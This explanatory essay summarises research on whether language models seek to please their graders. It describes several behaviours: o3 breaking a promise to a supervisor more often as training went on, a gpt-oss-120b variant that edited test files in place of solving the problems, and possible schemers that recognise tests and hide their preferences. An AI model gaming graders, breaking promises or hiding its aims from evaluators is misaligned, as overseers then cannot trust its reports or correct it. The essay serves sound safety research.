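A model that acts for the sake of an outcome should change its behaviour when its beliefs about how to get that outcome change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, uses this idea to test whether language models are trying to satisfy the grader. The grader is the automated process that scores their work in training.

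Researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents never described a model acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate. If each copy then wrote code in the style that graders preferred in its own documents, this would be evidence of reward-seeking.

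The test works only if graders and users prefer different styles. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the other parties shared it, so a model that switched styles could have been trying to please any of them.

To check the method, the researchers planted a known objective in each of three versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b: pleasing graders, pleasing users and pleasing OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right objective each time. The grader-pleasing version used a particular way of building lists 81 percentage points more often when graders supposedly liked it and users did not than when the reverse was true. Results for the user-pleasing version were less clear, and in three other sets of tasks it leaned slightly towards graders. The researchers suggest that the original model already favoured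 graders and that the planted objective was weak. That may be right, but the method still partly failed on a case where they knew the answer.

They then examined OpenAI's o3 model at different points in its reinforcement learning, using versions without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. This time the documents described graders as rewarding either finished work or honesty, and the company's leadership as wanting the opposite. The model broke its promise at these rates:

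| | Graders reward finished work | Graders reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The model's tendency to side with graders on questions of coding style also grew during training. Its choices between users and leadership changed much less, so later versions had probably not just become better at absorbing documents. But this evidence comes from a single training run, and the finished o3 also had safety training.

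The researchers also tested how learned cheating generalizes. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce a version of gpt-oss-120b that edited the test files instead of solving the problems. The original model shifted towards graders' preferred way of building lists by an average of 33 percentage points, and the cheating version by 86. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the shifts were 2 and 15 points. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the cheating models seem to have learned something broader than how to do that.

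These results come closer to showing a represented goal than CoinRun does, because the model's behaviour changed when its information about the grader changed. They do not show whether pleasing the grader was the model's final aim, since a schemer that wanted to avoid retraining would respond to the same information. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish these two possibilities.

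Evidence from inside a network could help show that a model represents its grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, whose internal states differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is good evidence that the representation affected the model's behaviour, provided that equally large changes to unrelated states did not have the same effect.

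### Models that suspect a test

All such experiments are harder to interpret if the model realizes it is in one. When Højmark and colleagues stated a grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the statement as a trap. One model sided with the user and explained that graders would reward it for doing so. An observer who saw only its choice would have concluded that it put users first.

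Implanting the belief through training is meant to avoid this, and the researchers found no clear sign that the models doubted what they had learned. The researchers are unsure whether the same will be true of more capable models, which might notice the implanted belief and hide their preferences. A negative result can also occur because a model failed to recall the documents while it was working, as sometimes happened.

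A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens the evidence from good behaviour in particular. Suppose an honest model keeps its promises in 95% of tests, and a reward-seeker that usually recognizes tests keeps them in 90%. One kept promise then multiplies the odds that a model is honest by only about 1.06 (0.95/0.90). Even 20 kept promises in independent tests would raise the odds only about threefold, whereas a single broken promise would halve them.
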